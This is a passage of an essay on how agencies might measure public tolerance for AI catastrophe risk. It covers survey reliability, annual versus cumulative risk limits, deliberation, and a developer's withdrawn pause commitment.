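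This insensitivity can raise or lower the average, depending on the options in the survey. It can also change how people rank relative to each other, because some are better with numbers than others. Imai and colleagues also found that the method of asking systematically affects the results. Most of this research uses gambles for money, so it too is indirect evidence about AI risk, and a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe is well outside its usual range.

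### Choosing a panel by its trolley answers

An agency might want a panel that balances people who are willing to sacrifice some people for others with people who are not. It could give volunteers sacrificial dilemmas and use the scores to choose members or weight their votes. Suppose the scores correlate at 0.2 with how much AI risk people would really accept. This is optimistic, since most of the measured links between dilemmas and real sacrifices are weaker.

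A correlation of 0.2 means that the dilemma scores account for 4 per cent (0.2 squared) of the variation in tolerance. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the dilemmas has a 56 per cent chance of being in the top half on tolerance, which is only slightly better than the 50 per cent the agency would get by guessing.

The agency would also learn little about any one member from her dilemma score. If she scores one standard deviation above average, the best guess is that her tolerance is 0.2 standard deviations above average. The uncertainty around that guess is √(1 − 0.04), or about 98 per cent, of what it would be without her score.

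Weighting the votes has the same problem. If the agency weights a randomly chosen panel of 100 people so that its dilemma scores match the public's, the result will be at most as precise as that of an unweighted panel of about 104. The agency could get the same benefit by inviting four more people, and it wouldn't have to explain to panel members why their answers to the footbridge dilemma made their votes count for less.

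Dilemma scores correlate too weakly with risk tolerance to identify tolerant individuals, but the agency could still noticeably bias a panel by selecting its members from one extreme. A panel drawn from the top tenth of scorers would be, on average, about 0.35 standard deviations more tolerant than the public.

### One per cent of what?

Suppose half the members of a panel would accept at most a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Over several decades, that limit allows much more risk if they meant 1 per cent a year than if they meant 1 per cent in total.

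If the chance is the same every year, a tolerated risk of 1 per cent a year becomes about 39 per cent over 50 years, because the probability of avoiding a catastrophe for all 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The table converts three limits in this way.

| Stated limit | Over 1 year | Over 10 years | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 1% | 9.6% | 39% |
| 10% a decade | 1.0% | 10% | 41% |
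| 1% in 50 years | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% |

Many people who say yes to the first limit would probably be horrified by the last number in its row. The first and third limits differ by a factor of about 50, but a hurried respondent might remember both as "1 per cent".

The period a risk limit covers matters when an agency compares public tolerance with expert estimates. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Spread evenly, a 10 per cent risk over a decade is about 1.05 per cent a year. That is slightly above a limit of 1 per cent a year, but more than 50 times the yearly risk under a limit of 1 per cent in 50 years.

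The article also gives the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent without a time period, so readers cannot compare it with either limit.

Assuming that every year carries the same risk may also be wrong. If the danger is concentrated in the few years when companies first build systems that surpass people, the risk could be 10 per cent in one of those years and close to zero afterwards. That risk would exceed a limit of 1 per cent a year but not a limit of 40 per cent over 50 years. A survey should therefore state the whole period and how the risk is spread over it.

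### Better questions

The simplest improvement is to ask several questions instead of one. If one question has a reliability of 0.4, six equally good questions measuring the same thing have a reliability of (6 × 0.4) / (1 + 5 × 0.4), or 0.8. Bagaïni and colleagues found that measures with several items were considerably more reliable than those with one, although the type of measure and its topic explained far more of the differences in stability than the number of items did.

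Extra questions mainly improve the ranking. If all six questions leave out the same drawback, the average will be just as wrong as before, and the agency will be more confident in it.

Concrete scenarios can help when they resemble the decision the agency has to make. In Bagaïni's data, whether two measures concerned the same subject, such as health or driving, explained 11 per cent of the variation in how well they correlated. Whether they were the same type of measure explained 7.5 per cent, and their reliability explained less than 1 per cent. An agency that wants to know about AI in ambulance dispatch should therefore ask about ambulance dispatch. It should not expect a vivid story alone to help, because naming a real disease made no reliable difference in the oxygen dilemma.

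Questions about AI risk should also state the benefits and who would be in danger. Otherwise, one person may imagine a cure for cancer and another a better chatbot, so they may accept different levels of risk even if they share the same values. Many experiments show that people's answers depend on who benefits and who might be harmed, but that doesn't prove that answers predict behaviour better when the questions include these details. Too many details may also make people overlook the probabilities.

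Asking the same people again can show whether they have a settled view. In *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022), researchers measured 2,266 people's attitudes to risk every day during 2020. Individuals' caution varied with the daily change in Covid-19 hospital admissions, even though comparisons of whole survey waves suggested stable attitudes. An agency that surveys people only once, the day after an AI accident, may be measuring their reaction to the news rather than a settled view.

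People can give the same answer twice and be mistaken both times. The agency could catch some of these mistakes by asking people for a yearly risk limit and a 50-year limit on separate days, then showing them what one implies for the other. A risk of 1 per cent a year adds up to about 39 per cent over 50 years, so someone who accepts the first but rejects the second has to revise one of her answers. Which one she changes is more informative than either original number.

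The most direct way to counter hypothetical bias is to let the answers affect a real decision. For example, a city that plans to use AI to sort requests for road repairs could ask residents how many urgent requests the system should be allowed to overlook, and commit to a 10 per cent chance of using their average answer as the limit. The tuberculosis experiment used the same kind of chance to give its choices real consequences at a manageable cost.

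There is strong evidence that real stakes can change people's answers about gambles with large prizes, but it doesn't apply to every decision. Mayiwar reports that the meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues found no difference between real and hypothetical decisions. Making the stakes real also works only for harms that a city can responsibly allow. A survey can't attach real stakes to a question about extinction, and people's limits for overlooked potholes may be a poor guide to their limits for mass death.

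Deliberation gives people time to learn about a risk and hear objections to their first answers. This should help most with unfamiliar subjects, where first answers may be based on little knowledge or thought. The Harvard event shows that an hour of argument can change people's beliefs, but not that the new beliefs were better. A panel that heard a different speaker might have changed its beliefs in the opposite direction.

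In a fair test, the agency would randomly assign people to hear the same arguments in different orders and from different speakers, then compare the limits they settled on. If the groups chose similar limits and their yearly and 50-year answers agreed, the agency would have more reason to trust the result. If each group moved towards the view of the speaker it heard first, the agency would have measured how persuasive those speakers were.

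### When an institution changes its limit

An institution can also state how much risk it accepts and then act differently. Ziosi and colleagues explain that established risk-management standards are meant to prevent this by having organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they analyse the risk. A limit set that early is harder to change to suit a finished product.

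Anthropic had promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. It removed these unilateral pause commitments in February 2026, arguing that the world may end up less safe if one careful developer stops while less careful ones carry on. Critics saw the change as evidence that companies drop their voluntary limits once they become expensive.

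When a company makes a promise while a decision is distant and withdraws it as the decision approaches, the change resembles hypothetical bias, as when a student says she wouldn't shock a mouse and then presses the button. But the student faces what is supposed to be the same choice twice, and may not notice that her answers differ. A company revises its policy deliberately, often with different people in charge and new information about its rivals, and it can publish its reasons.

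If Anthropic always aimed to reduce the total risk from AI, and came to believe that pausing while other developers continued would increase that risk, the same aim could support both its original policy and the revised one. The revision also does not reveal a single number for the risk the company tolerates, because a developer may consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction appalling and still continue if it thinks stopping would leave that chance unchanged or raise it.

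This defence has limits. Competition was predictable, and a promise to act whatever competitors do is valuable because it still holds when they do not stop. An employee may also have joined the company because of the promise, or a legislator may have thought a law less urgent. Withdrawing a commitment can therefore let people down in a way that changing a survey answer does not, even when the company has good reasons.

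Outsiders can better judge a company's change to its risk limit if they know which new fact prompted it, whether the company announced it before reaching the old limit, and what the new limit is. If a company says in advance which conditions would release it from a promise, the promise is weaker but easier to check.

### Conduct or considered judgement?

The case for relying on real choices is that they have consequences for the person choosing. Someone who says she would never accept a 1 in 10,000 risk for convenience may cross a busy road to save a minute. Holt and Laury concluded that people facing imaginary stakes can't predict how they would behave with large real ones, and underestimate how cautious they would be. If policy is supposed to reflect what people want, it seems odd to rely on what they guess they would choose instead of what they actually choose.

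Everyday conduct is a poor measure of tolerance for AI catastrophe. Someone who gives up a chatbot for fear of human extinction loses a useful tool and lowers the risk by almost nothing, so continuing to use it doesn't show that they accept the danger. Buying a product that endangers strangers doesn't show acceptance of that danger either, since the price doesn't reflect the risk to those strangers. Small experiments with real money are also a weak measure, because people's choices in one game barely predict their choices in the next.

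There is also a moral reason to let considered judgements guide policy. People who break the speed limit can sincerely support it and want the police to enforce it. They may speed because they are late or because everyone else does, and a law can help them live up to a standard they already accept. Calling an act acceptable is different from choosing to do it, so a person's conduct doesn't automatically override her view of what others should have to put up with.

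This argument is strongest when people have understood the risk, considered who bears it and kept their view when asked the question differently. It is much weaker when a respondent picked a number in ten seconds. People can also be unrealistic about a policy's drawbacks even after careful thought. Four in five Australians said they would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to make it safer. Some of them might change their minds if the delay held up a treatment for their own child.

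An agency should know whether support for the delay would last before imposing it, because a rule that people abandon at the first hardship won't protect anyone. To help predict this, it could study how people respond to smaller delays that already affect them, such as the wait for a new medicine to pass its safety trials. Their behaviour would not show that the people who changed their minds were right to do so, or that the strangers who would bear the extra risk had agreed to it.
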